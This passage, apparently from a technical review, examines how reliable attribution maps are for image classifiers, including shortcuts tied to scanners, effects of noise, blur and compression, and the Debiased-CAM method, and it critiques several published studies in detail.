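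But an instrument fault can break that link. If the gain of pixel 2 drifts 10% too high, the score becomes $s + d - 1.1d = s - 0.1d$, and some of the noise returns. An engineer therefore needs to know that the classifier depends on pixel 2, which is visible in the gradient map but not in the activation pattern.

The gradient map is the riskier of the two for a doctor. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the model relied on sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. A doctor who knows that it doesn't may lose trust in a sound model.

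Counting a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the label can also miss pixels that matter in combination. If the class depends on whether two pixels are equal, each pixel alone may be unrelated to the class, and both would count as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in some image tasks the information lies entirely in such combinations. They also consider it hard to estimate how much suppressors affect maps in practice, and expect the effect to differ between fields.

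### When the device predicts the label

Suppose a cancer centre with scanner A supplies 90% of the malignant liver scans in a balanced training set, and a general hospital with scanner B supplies 90% of the benign ones. A network that classifies scans only by which scanner produced them, a rule called a shortcut, will be right 90% of the time on this set. If every patient is then scanned with A, the network will label every scan malignant.

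Unlike a suppressor, a trace of the scanner is statistically related to the label in the training set. The activation pattern would therefore mark it as important, which is correct under that method's definition of importance. Analyzing the training images alone cannot show that the relation will disappear in another hospital.

Networks can pick up traces of a device without being trained to. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify how the image was taken or processed.

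For the camera tests, they collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the settings that the cameras had stored. To keep the subject of a picture from revealing the camera, they covered the central 95% of each image and used different photographers for training and testing. Random guessing among the nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, and exceeded 30% for some. Vignetting is strongest at the uncovered edges, so the traces may be weaker in the middle of the picture.

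Encoders also retained traces of image processing. Some encoders trained on images and text identified the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

To test whether such traces interfere with object recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. In one arrangement, training images of the correct class had a different JPEG quality from the test image, while those of all other classes had the same quality as the test image. This changed the accuracy of some encoders considerably. When all the training images had one quality and the test image another, accuracy was only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which changes the quality of every test image, could therefore miss the problem.

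They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. One encoder was nearly perfect when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the partner, but its accuracy fell below 85% when the rest came from the same type as the photograph it was given. Because both photographs in a pair show the same scene, differences in what people photograph with phones cannot explain the result.

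Encoders trained on heavily altered copies of images were the least affected. In an additional experiment, training an image-and-text encoder with such alterations reduced the camera traces. Ramos and colleagues still could not identify the cause with certainty. Their results concern predictions and retrieval, so the results show that networks can use camera traces, but not whether an attribution map would reveal this.

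### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) created shortcuts to test whether maps would reveal them. In one dataset, they pasted a ball into every picture of a cat and none of a dog. In another, with five kinds of fruit, apples appeared only in front of apple trees. They trained EfficientNet and MobileNet networks on each dataset, with and without the shortcut.

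The networks did learn the shortcuts, as their accuracy shows:

| Training data | Network | Test images with the shortcut | Test images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with balls | EfficientNet | 99% | 74% |
| Cats with balls | MobileNet | 97% | 80% |
| Apples with apple trees | EfficientNet | 97% | 77% |
| Apples with apple trees | MobileNet | 98% | 77% |

The researchers then computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Score-CAM, a gradient-free variant of Grad-CAM. In networks trained without the shortcut, 70 to 90% of the total attribution in cat pictures fell on the cat, and at most about 10% on the ball. In networks that had learned the shortcut, the cat's share dropped to 20–50% and the ball's rose to 30–80%. All four methods can thus expose a shortcut when it is a small, distinct object.

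The maps of dogs were misleading. They marked the dog about as strongly as before, but in the EfficientNet with the ball shortcut, replacing the marked regions with random values lowered the prediction by an average of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.04 for random regions. The network apparently recognised a dog by the absence of a ball, and a map can't mark something that isn't in the image. In the liver example, a visible mark left by scanner A might show up in the maps of malignant scans, while the maps of benign scans from scanner B would show nothing wrong.

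For the apples, the share of attribution on the fruit fell by about 50 percentage points in EfficientNet. Replacing the most important regions lowered the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.07 in the two networks, compared with 0.13 for random regions. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that all the methods detected the background. The falling share on the apple supports this, but the replacement test would give the same result if the maps had marked the wrong part of the background. The researchers also knew where each apple was and had a network without the shortcut for comparison, which a hospital usually lacks.

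A map that finds an artefact may not show the artefact's full extent. *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reports a test on 700,000 spectra of light from solar flares. Each spectrum is a row of brightness values, not a picture. The researchers copied every spectrum and inserted a small artefact at the centre of each copy. They then trained a network to tell the copies from the originals, which differed only in the artefact.

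The networks reached almost perfect accuracy, and Grad-CAM marked the artefact. But in some training runs it marked only one side of the artefact, along with parts of the spectrum that could not help the prediction. The researchers suggest that a network has little reason to learn the rest of the artefact once part of it is enough. Averaging the maps of many separately trained networks covered the artefact evenly, though some importance remained elsewhere. The averaged map is a better description of the artefact but may be a less accurate explanation of each network, because if a network uses only the left half, a map of that half is correct.

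### Patterns too faint to see

The ball, the apple tree and the inserted artefact were easy to see once someone looked, but a sensor's fixed pattern can identify the device even when it is invisible. Suppose the pattern raises or lowers each of 224 × 224 pixels by half a grey level, and every pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. At any one pixel, the pattern is only a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. But a network can combine all the pixels, adding those where the pattern is positive and subtracting those where it is negative. The pattern contributes $0.5 \times 50{,}176 = 25{,}088$ to this sum, about 11 times the noise's standard deviation of $10 \times 224 = 2{,}240$. Real scenes add variation of their own, which makes the pattern harder to detect.

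An attribution map would spread the attribution just as thinly. Suppose half of a "malignant" score comes from such a pattern and half from a lesion of 20 × 20 pixels, and the map divides each half evenly among the pixels responsible. Each lesion pixel then gets about 126 times as much attribution as a pixel elsewhere. On a display with 255 brightness levels, the lesion appears at full brightness and everything else at level 2, which looks black. The 400 most important pixels all lie in the lesion. The problem is visible only when the attribution is summed, because about half of the total lies outside the lesion.

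Schaaf and colleagues measured the share of total attribution inside a region and the share of top pixels inside it, and found that the two can disagree. Grad-CAM often did well on total attribution but poorly on top pixels. Adding up attribution over regions could therefore help expose a diffuse shortcut, but only if the method assigns the faint contributions correctly.

Summing a map's values by region does not help identify an instrument's effect when that effect appears in the object itself. If scanner A produces sharper images and the network detects the sharpness in the texture of the liver, the map will mark the liver. The map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not whether it used the tissue or the way the scanner rendered it.

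A more direct test is to measure accuracy on images in which device and label vary independently. The networks with planted shortcuts lost 17 to 25 percentage points of accuracy on images without the shortcut, a drop that can be measured without a map. The same comparison would work for a pattern too faint to see, provided that both scanners have been used on patients with and without the disease.

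## Measured effects of noise, compression and contrast loss

A corrupted image can also disturb the attribution map of a network that was trained on good images. Researchers measure this by keeping the trained network fixed, corrupting its input in software and comparing the maps before and after. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) tests ten attribution methods this way on eight networks and three medical image collections. Many maps changed substantially, but the ranking of the methods depended on the network and the similarity measure.

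### Three corruptions and an attack

The test images were 2,005 close-up photographs of skin lesions, 1,000 OCT scans of the retina and 624 chest X-rays of children, all at 224 × 224 pixels. Four of the eight networks were convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt). The other four were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a step called attention to compute how much each patch should draw on the others. On clean images, all eight networks were between 91% and 95% accurate.

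For the convolutional networks, the researchers computed maps with the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two variants of Grad-CAM, including Grad-CAM++, which also uses second-order gradients to weight the feature maps. For the transformers, they used AttnLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers. They also combined Grad-CAM++ with LibraGrad, which changes how gradients pass backwards through a transformer. They kept only the positive attributions in every map.

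The simulated corruptions came from MedMNIST-C, a published collection, at the default strength. Speckle multiplies the image by random noise, while contrast loss and JPEG compression always produce the same error for a given image.

The researchers also attacked the maps directly. The attack looks for an image $x'$ that lowers the average attribution of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. If $P$ is the set of those pixels, it minimises

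$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} M_i(x') + \lambda L(x'),$$

where $L$ is a penalty for moving away from the original class and $\lambda = 0.0001$. No pixel value may change by more than 2/255, or two grey levels. The optimiser takes up to 100 steps and keeps the best image that still has its original label. Because this is slow, the researchers attacked only 100 random images per method.

### The agreement score

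Repetto and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, L2 distance and a new score that tolerates small shifts. To compute the score, they replace each pixel of a map with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it and scale the result to sum to one. If $D_a$ and $D_b$ are two maps treated in this way and $\bar D$ is their average, the agreement is

$$A = 1 - \frac12 \sum_i D_{a,i} \log_2 \frac{D_{a,i}}{\bar D_i} - \frac12 \sum_i D_{b,i} \log_2 \frac{D_{b,i}}{\bar D_i}.$$

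The part subtracted from 1 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose each of two maps has all its importance on a single pixel, and the two pixels are neighbours in the same row. Smoothing spreads each pixel's importance over nine pixels, and six of the nine overlap, so the agreement is 2/3. The agreement falls to 1/3 if the pixels are two columns apart and to 0 if they are three columns apart, the same as for pixels in opposite corners. The smoothing therefore compensates only for very small shifts, since three pixels are little more than 1% of the width of these images.

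Agreement can also be high between unrelated maps. Two maps of independent, normally distributed noise, with negative values set to zero, have an agreement of about 0.9 after smoothing, because smoothing makes both fairly even. Real gradient maps are less even, so their chance level of agreement is probably lower. Comparing the maps of different images would have measured that level, but the researchers do not report such a comparison. Without it, an agreement of 0.75 is hard to interpret.

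### Results for ResNet-50

The table gives the average SSIM between the maps before and after each change, for ResNet-50 on the skin images. The network's accuracy on the clean test set was 0.91.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast loss | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
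| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Attack | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Contrast loss barely affected accuracy but considerably changed the integrated gradients and plain gradient maps. Grad-CAM++ was robust to all three corruptions. The attack degraded it much more, even though it changed no pixel by more than two grey levels. The attack's effect also varied more between images, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for contrast loss.

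The calculations for Grad-CAM suggested that its coarse grid would protect it from pixel noise but not from errors that affect whole regions. Contrast loss affects whole regions, yet Grad-CAM++ had its best score under contrast loss. This is only weak evidence against the expectation, because the simulated contrast loss was so mild that accuracy barely changed.

Grad-CAM++ was much less stable on ConvNeXt. Contrast loss left the network's accuracy on the skin images at 0.93, but the SSIM of its Grad-CAM++ maps was only 0.58, about the same as for the plain gradient (0.57) and lower than for integrated gradients (0.67). The good results for Grad-CAM++ therefore come mainly from the three older convolutional designs.

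DeepLIFT and gradient times input have identical figures for ConvNeXt under every corruption and on every image set. The software probably did not recognise ConvNeXt's activations and used ordinary gradients for both methods. If so, the researchers tested seven different methods on this network instead of eight.

L2 distance gives a different order again. Comparing L2 distances makes sense for one method under different corruptions but is a poor way to judge which method is more stable. A Grad-CAM++ map usually covers a broad area with high values, whereas a gradient map such as SmoothGrad's has many dark pixels and a few bright ones, so a moderate change in the Grad-CAM++ map adds up to a larger distance. Under speckle on ResNet-50, for example, the L2 distance is 25.3 for Grad-CAM++ and 9.6 for SmoothGrad.

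The attack on the plain gradient may also have been weaker than it could have been. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, which gives the optimiser no direction to move in. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus functions, but Repetto and colleagues do not mention doing so. Under attack, the plain gradient's agreement score was 0.44 to 0.49 on ConvNeXt, which has smooth activations, and 0.51 to 0.76 on the three ReLU networks. The lower scores on ConvNeXt fit this explanation, though the networks differ in other ways too.

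### Maps of changed predictions

Repetto and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can change greatly "despite unchanged predictions". The attack supports this, because it accepts only images whose predicted label stays the same. The simulated corruptions are weaker evidence, because the researchers applied them to every test image and do not mention excluding those whose predicted label changed.

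Speckle lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin images from 0.91 to 0.73, so at least 18% of the images went from a correct label to a wrong one. When the label changes, a changed map may correctly explain the new decision. If the pairs with changed labels had an average SSIM of 0.5, the remaining pairs would need an average of 0.84 to produce the overall figure of 0.78 for Grad-CAM++.

Results on the other image sets are consistent with this problem. Speckle lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 percentage points on the retinal scans, 18 on the skin images and 30 on the X-rays. The SSIM of the Grad-CAM++ maps was 0.92, 0.78 and 0.68 respectively. Changed labels may have lowered the average similarity, or speckle may simply have disturbed the X-rays more, which would have affected both the maps and the predictions. Separate averages for images with unchanged labels would distinguish the two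 explanations.

The results for contrast loss are more convincing. Accuracy fell by only one point on the skin images, so changed labels probably account for little of the difference. The retinal scans also provide fairly good evidence on speckle, because ResNet-50 was still 89% accurate on them but the SSIM of its plain gradient maps was only 0.32.

### SmoothGrad's constant score

The researchers name SmoothGrad as the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, its SSIM was 0.61 or 0.62 under every type of image degradation, and its L2 distance stayed between 9.49 and 9.60. Contrast loss lowered this network's accuracy by one point and speckle lowered it by 18, but SmoothGrad's scores were nearly the same in both cases.

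The method's own random sampling may have caused most of the difference between the maps. If SmoothGrad adds new random noise to its copies of the image each time, two maps of the same unaltered image will differ, and their SSIM might be about 0.62 even without any corruption. A method that was insensitive to contrast loss should score close to 1.

The other networks show a similar pattern. On the skin images, SmoothGrad's SSIM depended more on the network than on the corruption. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 for DenseNet-121, from 0.77 to 0.84 for VGG16 and from 0.81 to 0.82 for ConvNeXt.

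Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad's maps moved further from the originals when Repetto and colleagues allowed the attack to change each pixel by up to 16/255. Random sampling may therefore limit how similar the maps can be, with small errors hardly reducing that similarity and large errors reducing it further. New noise at every step could also hinder the attack, because it would keep changing the map that the optimiser is trying to alter.

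This remains an inference, since the researchers do not report whether both maps in a pair used the same noise or how many copies went into each. Computing SmoothGrad twice on each clean image would settle the matter. More copies would also raise the ceiling if sampling is the cause. Suppose the correlation between two maps of the same image is 0.62. Averaging four times as many copies cuts the sampling variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to

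$$\frac{0.62}{0.62 + 0.38/4} \approx 0.87 .$$

### Vision transformers

AttnLRP did better than LibraGrad on all three measures under attack. Under the simulated corruptions, which method did better often depended on the measure, as with the standard vision transformer (ViT) on skin images.

| Change to the image | AttnLRP, agreement | LibraGrad, agreement | AttnLRP, SSIM | LibraGrad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
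| Contrast loss | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Speckle | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Attack | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

LibraGrad has the higher agreement under every corruption and AttnLRP has the higher SSIM, with exceptions for particular datasets and networks. On the retinal scans, AttnLRP had the higher agreement under JPEG compression for three of the four transformers. On MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images, LibraGrad scored higher on both measures when the skin images lost contrast. LibraGrad's SSIM on MedViT was 0.92 for contrast loss but 0.28 in the separate attack on clean images.

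Part of the conflict may come from how SSIM treats dark areas. Its formula contains small constants that keep it stable when both images are nearly uniform. With the usual constants and pixel values from 0 to 1, two windows with the same average brightness but unrelated detail have an SSIM of 0.04 when the detail has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.82 when the standard deviation is 0.01. A map with a few bright pixels on a dark background can therefore get a high SSIM even if the faint parts change completely.

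The retinal scans may show this effect in a convolutional network. When the images lost contrast, ResNet-50's integrated gradients maps had almost the same agreement on skin images (0.74) as on retinal scans (0.73), but their SSIM was lower on skin images (0.52) than on retinal scans (0.73).

For AttnLRP on ViT, JPEG compression reduced agreement more than the attack did, to 0.59 compared with 0.87. The attack could change each pixel by at most two grey levels, while the corruptions had no such limit, so these figures do not show that ordinary compression is more harmful than an attack of equal size.

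### Noise and AI-image detectors

Noise had an even more extreme effect in a study of a different task. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (July 2026) built a network to detect AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They wanted to know whether a seller or moderator could use an attribution map as evidence for the network's classification.

To test the maps, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to an image, which is about 8 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each of two noise samples, they calculated one minus the rank correlation between the original map and the new one, and called the larger value the maximum sensitivity. It is 0 if the noise leaves the ranking unchanged and around 1 if the two rankings are unrelated.

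The average was between 0.91 and 1.09 for integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Two unrelated maps on a 24 × 24 grid, the size these researchers used, would average about 1.02, so the noise had reordered the importance of the cells almost arbitrarily. Control maps that ignored the detector scored 0 because noise in the image could not affect them.

The sample may have been very small. The run covered 184 images, but the researchers' standard settings measure sensitivity on only 10 of them. The researchers also do not report how often the noise changed the detector's classification in this test. That matters because such a detector relies on faint statistical traces spread across the whole photograph, and noise may destroy them. If it does, a large change in the map could be correct.

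The result for Grad-CAM++ looks very different from its high SSIM on ResNet-50, but the two tests used different networks, tasks and measures. Rank correlation weights all cells equally, including those with almost no importance, whose order a tiny error can reverse. Grad-CAM++ maps could therefore keep their main bright region and still have a low rank correlation. Kuturin and colleagues do not report SSIM or top-k overlap for this test, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the measure.

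Attention rollout maps were almost completely stable under JPEG compression at quality 70, with a rank correlation of over 0.99 between the maps before and after compression. The method estimates each patch's contribution to the final result by multiplying the attention values of successive layers. It does not use the last part of the detector, which turns the encoder's output into a decision, so its maps cannot reflect changes there.

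When Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions that attention rollout ranked highest, the detector's score fell more than when they blurred random regions, so attention rollout still contained useful information. Integrated gradients also passed this test, while Grad-CAM++ did not. But the result depends on the detector. With an earlier version that labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no method did measurably better than random on those photographs. Researchers who report that a map is stable should therefore also test whether it contains information about the particular network.

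### What to compare the change with

A similarity of 0.6 between the maps for a clean and a corrupted image is hard to interpret without the score for an unchanged image. For methods that use random numbers, researchers can measure that score by computing the map twice on the same image. Reusing the same random numbers for the clean and corrupted images removes most of the random variation from the comparison. Methods with no random step, such as the plain gradient, should produce the same map on both runs apart from small rounding differences.

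Differences between retrained networks provide another comparison. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of a network on the same images, changing only the random starting weights and the random choices made during training. For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, then divided the length of $\mu$ by the length of $\sigma$ to get a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio below 1 means the differences between the networks' maps are larger than the average map.

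For ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, the ratio was 0.59 for the plain gradient, 0.70 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for Grad-CAM at the last layers. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1 in any of the tests, which also included two other networks and CIFAR-10.

These ratios can be converted into a similarity between two networks. If $R$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the expected cosine similarity between the maps of two separately trained networks is roughly

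$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2} = \frac{R^2}{1 + R^2} .$$

The cosine similarity between maps before and after retraining is 0.26 for the plain gradient and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. Scanner noise that reduced a gradient map's similarity to 0.8 would therefore change the map much less than retraining does. An engineer debugging one particular network can ignore the retraining figure, but it matters to a doctor who wants to learn which tissue indicates disease, because the map from an equally accurate network might highlight different tissue.

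Retraining also affects comparisons between networks trained on clean and corrupted images, because their maps would differ somewhat even if both networks had seen the same images. To separate the effect of corruption from that of retraining, researchers need several networks for each kind of training data. Woerl and colleagues found that averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, which would bring the plain gradient's ratio to roughly 3.2.

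Researchers can test how strongly a measure penalises harmless shifts by moving a map one pixel and comparing it with the original. A fine-grained gradient map may score badly, although the shift would not matter to a clinician. An enlarged Grad-CAM map will hardly be affected because its values change gradually from pixel to pixel. This smoothness, rather than any special resistance to corruption, may explain part of Grad-CAM++'s high SSIM in the tests on medical images.

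### Simulated corruptions and real recordings

Repetto and colleagues applied these corruptions to finished images, at strengths that do not correspond to the measured error of any camera or scanner. In a real device, noise enters before processing and resizing. Reducing an image to a quarter of its width and height by averaging combines 16 pixels into one, which cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, whereas noise that researchers add after resizing keeps its full strength.

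Speckle is the least realistic of the three corruptions for the skin photographs and X-rays, because those imaging methods do not produce this kind of interference noise. Retinal OCT does, but its scans already contained speckle before the researchers added more. The skin and X-ray results show how maps respond to noise that grows with brightness, rather than to the noise those instruments produce.

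JPEG compression is more realistic, because the software rounds values the same way a camera or archive would. Contrast loss may resemble a change in exposure or display settings, but one fixed strength cannot represent the range found in hospitals.

A researcher could avoid these assumptions by photographing the same lesion several times without moving the camera and comparing the maps for images whose labels did not change. The differences would include the effects of the camera's shot noise, read noise and processing at their actual strength. Detecting a systematic error would still require a reference image from a calibrated instrument.

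## Measured effects of blur, colour shift and change of device

Blur and colour shift are usually systematic errors. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) measures how such errors change Grad-CAM maps and trains networks to resist the change. The paper calls these errors "bias", in the engineering sense.

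### Blur, colour and darkness

For the blur experiments, the researchers scaled photographs from three collections to at most 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and spread each point of light in a bell-shaped pattern with a standard deviation σ of up to 32 pixels. Inception v3, a convolutional network, named the object in photographs from Imagenette and the wearer's activity in 44,902 pictures from wearable cameras. A combined image-and-text network wrote captions for everyday scenes from COCO.

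They simulated colour shift on the wearable-camera pictures by multiplying the red, green and blue values by different constants, as a wrong white balance does. The neutral setting was 6,600 kelvin (cloudy daylight), and they shifted it by up to 5,400 kelvin towards orange or blue. A camera set for cloudy daylight would record an orange shift of about 3,600 kelvin under a household halogen bulb.

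For lighting, they mixed a daytime and a night-time photograph taken from the same position:

$$I_\rho = (1-\rho)\, I_{\text{day}} + \rho\, I_{\text{night}} .$$

Nightfall changes the scene, and a perfect camera would record that change too, so only the blur and colour experiments simulate measurement error. The blur was very strong, partly because the researchers wanted to cover deliberate blurring for privacy. For their user studies, they chose pictures that about half the people in a pilot test could not recognise at σ = 32. A slightly out-of-focus camera produces much less blur.

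### How far the maps drifted

Zhang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each map and the ordinary network's map of the clean photograph. This correlation, which they call faithfulness, is closer to a measure of stability.

The average correlation fell as blur increased in all three collections, and for captions it was low even at σ = 1. Colour shifts changed the maps less than blur did. Orange shifts changed them more than blue ones, because the same step in colour temperature alters pixel values more on the orange side. In pilot tests, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression caused small changes, and brightness and contrast caused very small ones. Repetto and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM++ was most stable under contrast loss on ResNet-50.

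The researchers plot the averages as curves without listing the values, but they report numbers for individual pictures. The table gives these numbers for the ordinary network, using one picture for each type of change.

| Change to the picture | Confidence in the correct label | Correlation with the clean map |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blur, σ = 32 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Orange shift of 3,600 kelvin | 0.83 | 0.84 |
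| Blue shift of 3,600 kelvin | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 40% night | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 80% night | 0.03 | 0.37 |

In the two cases where the map changed most, the network also gave the correct label a probability close to zero, yet the map still showed the evidence for that label. The map can also change when the prediction does not. In a photograph of a man and a fish, the network still predicted "fish" at σ = 16, with 39% confidence, but the map marked the man or the background.

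Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the predicted label stayed the same. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how completely and how accurately a network finds each class. This area also fell as the errors grew, so, as in the tests on medical images, some of the maps may have changed because the network's decision changed.

Part of the drift may come from explaining the probability instead of the score. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $S_j$ its score, the gradient that Grad-CAM uses at the feature maps $A$ is

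$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c \sum_{j \ne c} p_j \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial A} \right).$$

The map therefore compares the evidence for "fish" with the evidence for the other classes, giving the most weight to the most probable ones. If blur makes "dog" the most probable alternative, the map can change even where the evidence for "fish" stays the same.

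### Training a network to reproduce the clean map

Zhang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning, or continuing to train a network on degraded pictures with their correct labels. This improved predictions on blurred pictures but barely improved the maps. On colour-shifted pictures, performance stayed about the same, and the fine-tuned network's maps were less similar to the clean maps than the ordinary network's were.

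Their remedy, Debiased-CAM, adds the map to the training goals. They train an ordinary network on clean photographs and save its Grad-CAM map $M$ for each one. They then degrade a copy of each photograph by a random amount $b$ and train a second network on these copies. The second network has to predict the label $y$, reproduce the clean map and estimate the amount of degradation. With hats for the network's own values, its training loss is

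$$L = L_y(y, \hat y) + \omega_M L_M(M, \hat M) + \omega_b L_b(b, \hat b).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the other two are mean squared errors weighted by the constants $\omega_M$ and $\omega_b$.

The second network receives the degraded picture and the class to explain, which is the correct class during training and the user's choice afterwards. In use, it has no access to the clean photograph. The Grad-CAM calculation is built into the network as fixed layers, with no separate branch to draw the map, so training can change the map only by changing the network's weights.

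On the blurred wearable-camera pictures, Debiased-CAM raised the correlation with the clean map by up to 229% compared with the ordinary network, while fine-tuning raised it by less than 44%. The final correlation depends heavily on the starting value, since an increase of 229% could take it from 0.10 to 0.33 or from 0.28 to 0.92. Debiased-CAM also improved predictions on degraded pictures.

For the individual pictures in the table, Debiased-CAM raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.96 at σ = 32 and from 0.37 to 0.83 at 80% night. Under milder changes, it did better than the ordinary network for the orange shift (0.90 compared with 0.84), equally well at σ = 16, and worse for the blue shift (0.91 compared with 0.98) and at 40% night (0.78 compared with 0.97). A laboratory whose camera has only small errors might therefore gain little from the method, though six results from three pictures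 are weak evidence.

### How people judged the maps

Two online studies tested whether people notice the difference. Both used the same ten Imagenette pictures, one per class, at σ = 0, 16 or 32.

In the first study, 32 participants looked at each sharp, labelled picture and marked the cells of a 5 × 5 grid that mattered for the label. They then saw the picture at one of the three blur levels, with three maps side by side: the ordinary network's map of the sharp picture, its map of the blurred picture, and the Debiased-CAM map. They rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the label.

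For blurred pictures, the clean map scored 7.8 on average, the Debiased-CAM map 6.0 to 7.2 and the ordinary network's blurred map 3.1 to 5.0. The Debiased-CAM map's correlation with the cells that participants had marked was 69 to 79% as high as the clean map's, compared with 21 to 44% for the ordinary network's blurred map.

The second study, with 155 participants after exclusions, tested whether the maps help people check a label. Each participant saw seven of the pictures, each with a label and only one map, and divided their confidence among ten possible labels. They also rated how helpful the map was, before and after seeing the sharp picture.

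At a blur of σ = 16, participants chose the wrong label in 18.2% of trials with the ordinary network's map and in 9.5% with Debiased-CAM. If the 1,085 trials were spread evenly over the nine combinations of blur and map, these rates correspond to about 22 and 11 errors. This is weak evidence that Debiased-CAM improved decisions, because the overall effect of map type on correct labels had p = 0.043, and Zhang and colleagues had set a significance threshold of p < 0.001 to account for their many comparisons. Helpfulness ratings differed more clearly, averaging 1.56 for Debiased-CAM and 0.15 for the ordinary map on a scale from −3 to 3.

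At σ = 32, participants still preferred the Debiased-CAM maps, but no type of map improved their labels. One participant thought a misleading map made the blurry picture clearer, then saw the sharp picture and realised the map marked the wrong place. Another rejected an accurate map until they saw the sharp picture, which showed a dog.

The choice of pictures favoured a large effect, because the researchers selected cases in which the ordinary network's map at strong blur visibly marked the wrong objects. The displayed label also seems to have been correct every time, so the study tested only whether a map helps people accept a correct label. A network that always marked a plausible object could do well in this test and still mislead people when its prediction was wrong.

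### What a restored map describes

Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary network's drifted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning", but they object that such maps conflict with what users expect and can damage trust. Replacing them with clean maps would hide how that network handled the blurred picture. Debiased-CAM avoids this by changing the network as well as the map, and the researchers take the improved predictions as evidence that the new network "sees through the bias".

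This answer is reasonable for Grad-CAM but would not carry over easily to pixel-level maps. Suppose the correct score is simply $x_1$, and blur moves a quarter of each pixel's light into the other pixel:

$$y_1 = 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2 .$$

A network that corrects this blur perfectly computes $x_1 = 1.5y_1 - 0.5y_2$. The clean gradient map is (1, 0), but this network's map is (1.5, −0.5) because it uses pixel 2 to subtract the stray light. If the network were forced to reproduce the clean map, its score would be $y_1$, which still contains light from pixel 2. At this scale, a network cannot both undo the blur and keep the clean map.

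Grad-CAM largely avoids the conflict because its cells are large. A standard Inception v3 network ends in an 8 × 8 grid, so each cell is about 125 pixels wide in a picture 1,000 pixels wide. Even at σ = 32, most of the light stays in the same cell or moves to an adjacent one.

The retrained network's map could still mislead, because each cell in the last layer can draw on a large part of the picture. The network might recognise the fish partly from the man's posture but gather this evidence in the cells over the fish, and the map would then mark only the fish. Hiding the fish in the blurred picture and measuring how far the score falls would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. They warn that someone could use the same kind of training to make an unfair network's maps look fair.

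The method also assumes that the clean maps are right. If the first network relied on a trace of the scanner, the second would learn to reproduce a map of that trace. The researchers recommend checking the clean maps first.

### Eye photographs from other sources

Real changes of device are harder to study because the patients usually change too. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, tested saliency maps for glaucoma. This disease damages the optic nerve and narrows the rim of tissue in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Early loss appears mostly in the upper and lower parts of the disc's temporal side, which faces the temple.

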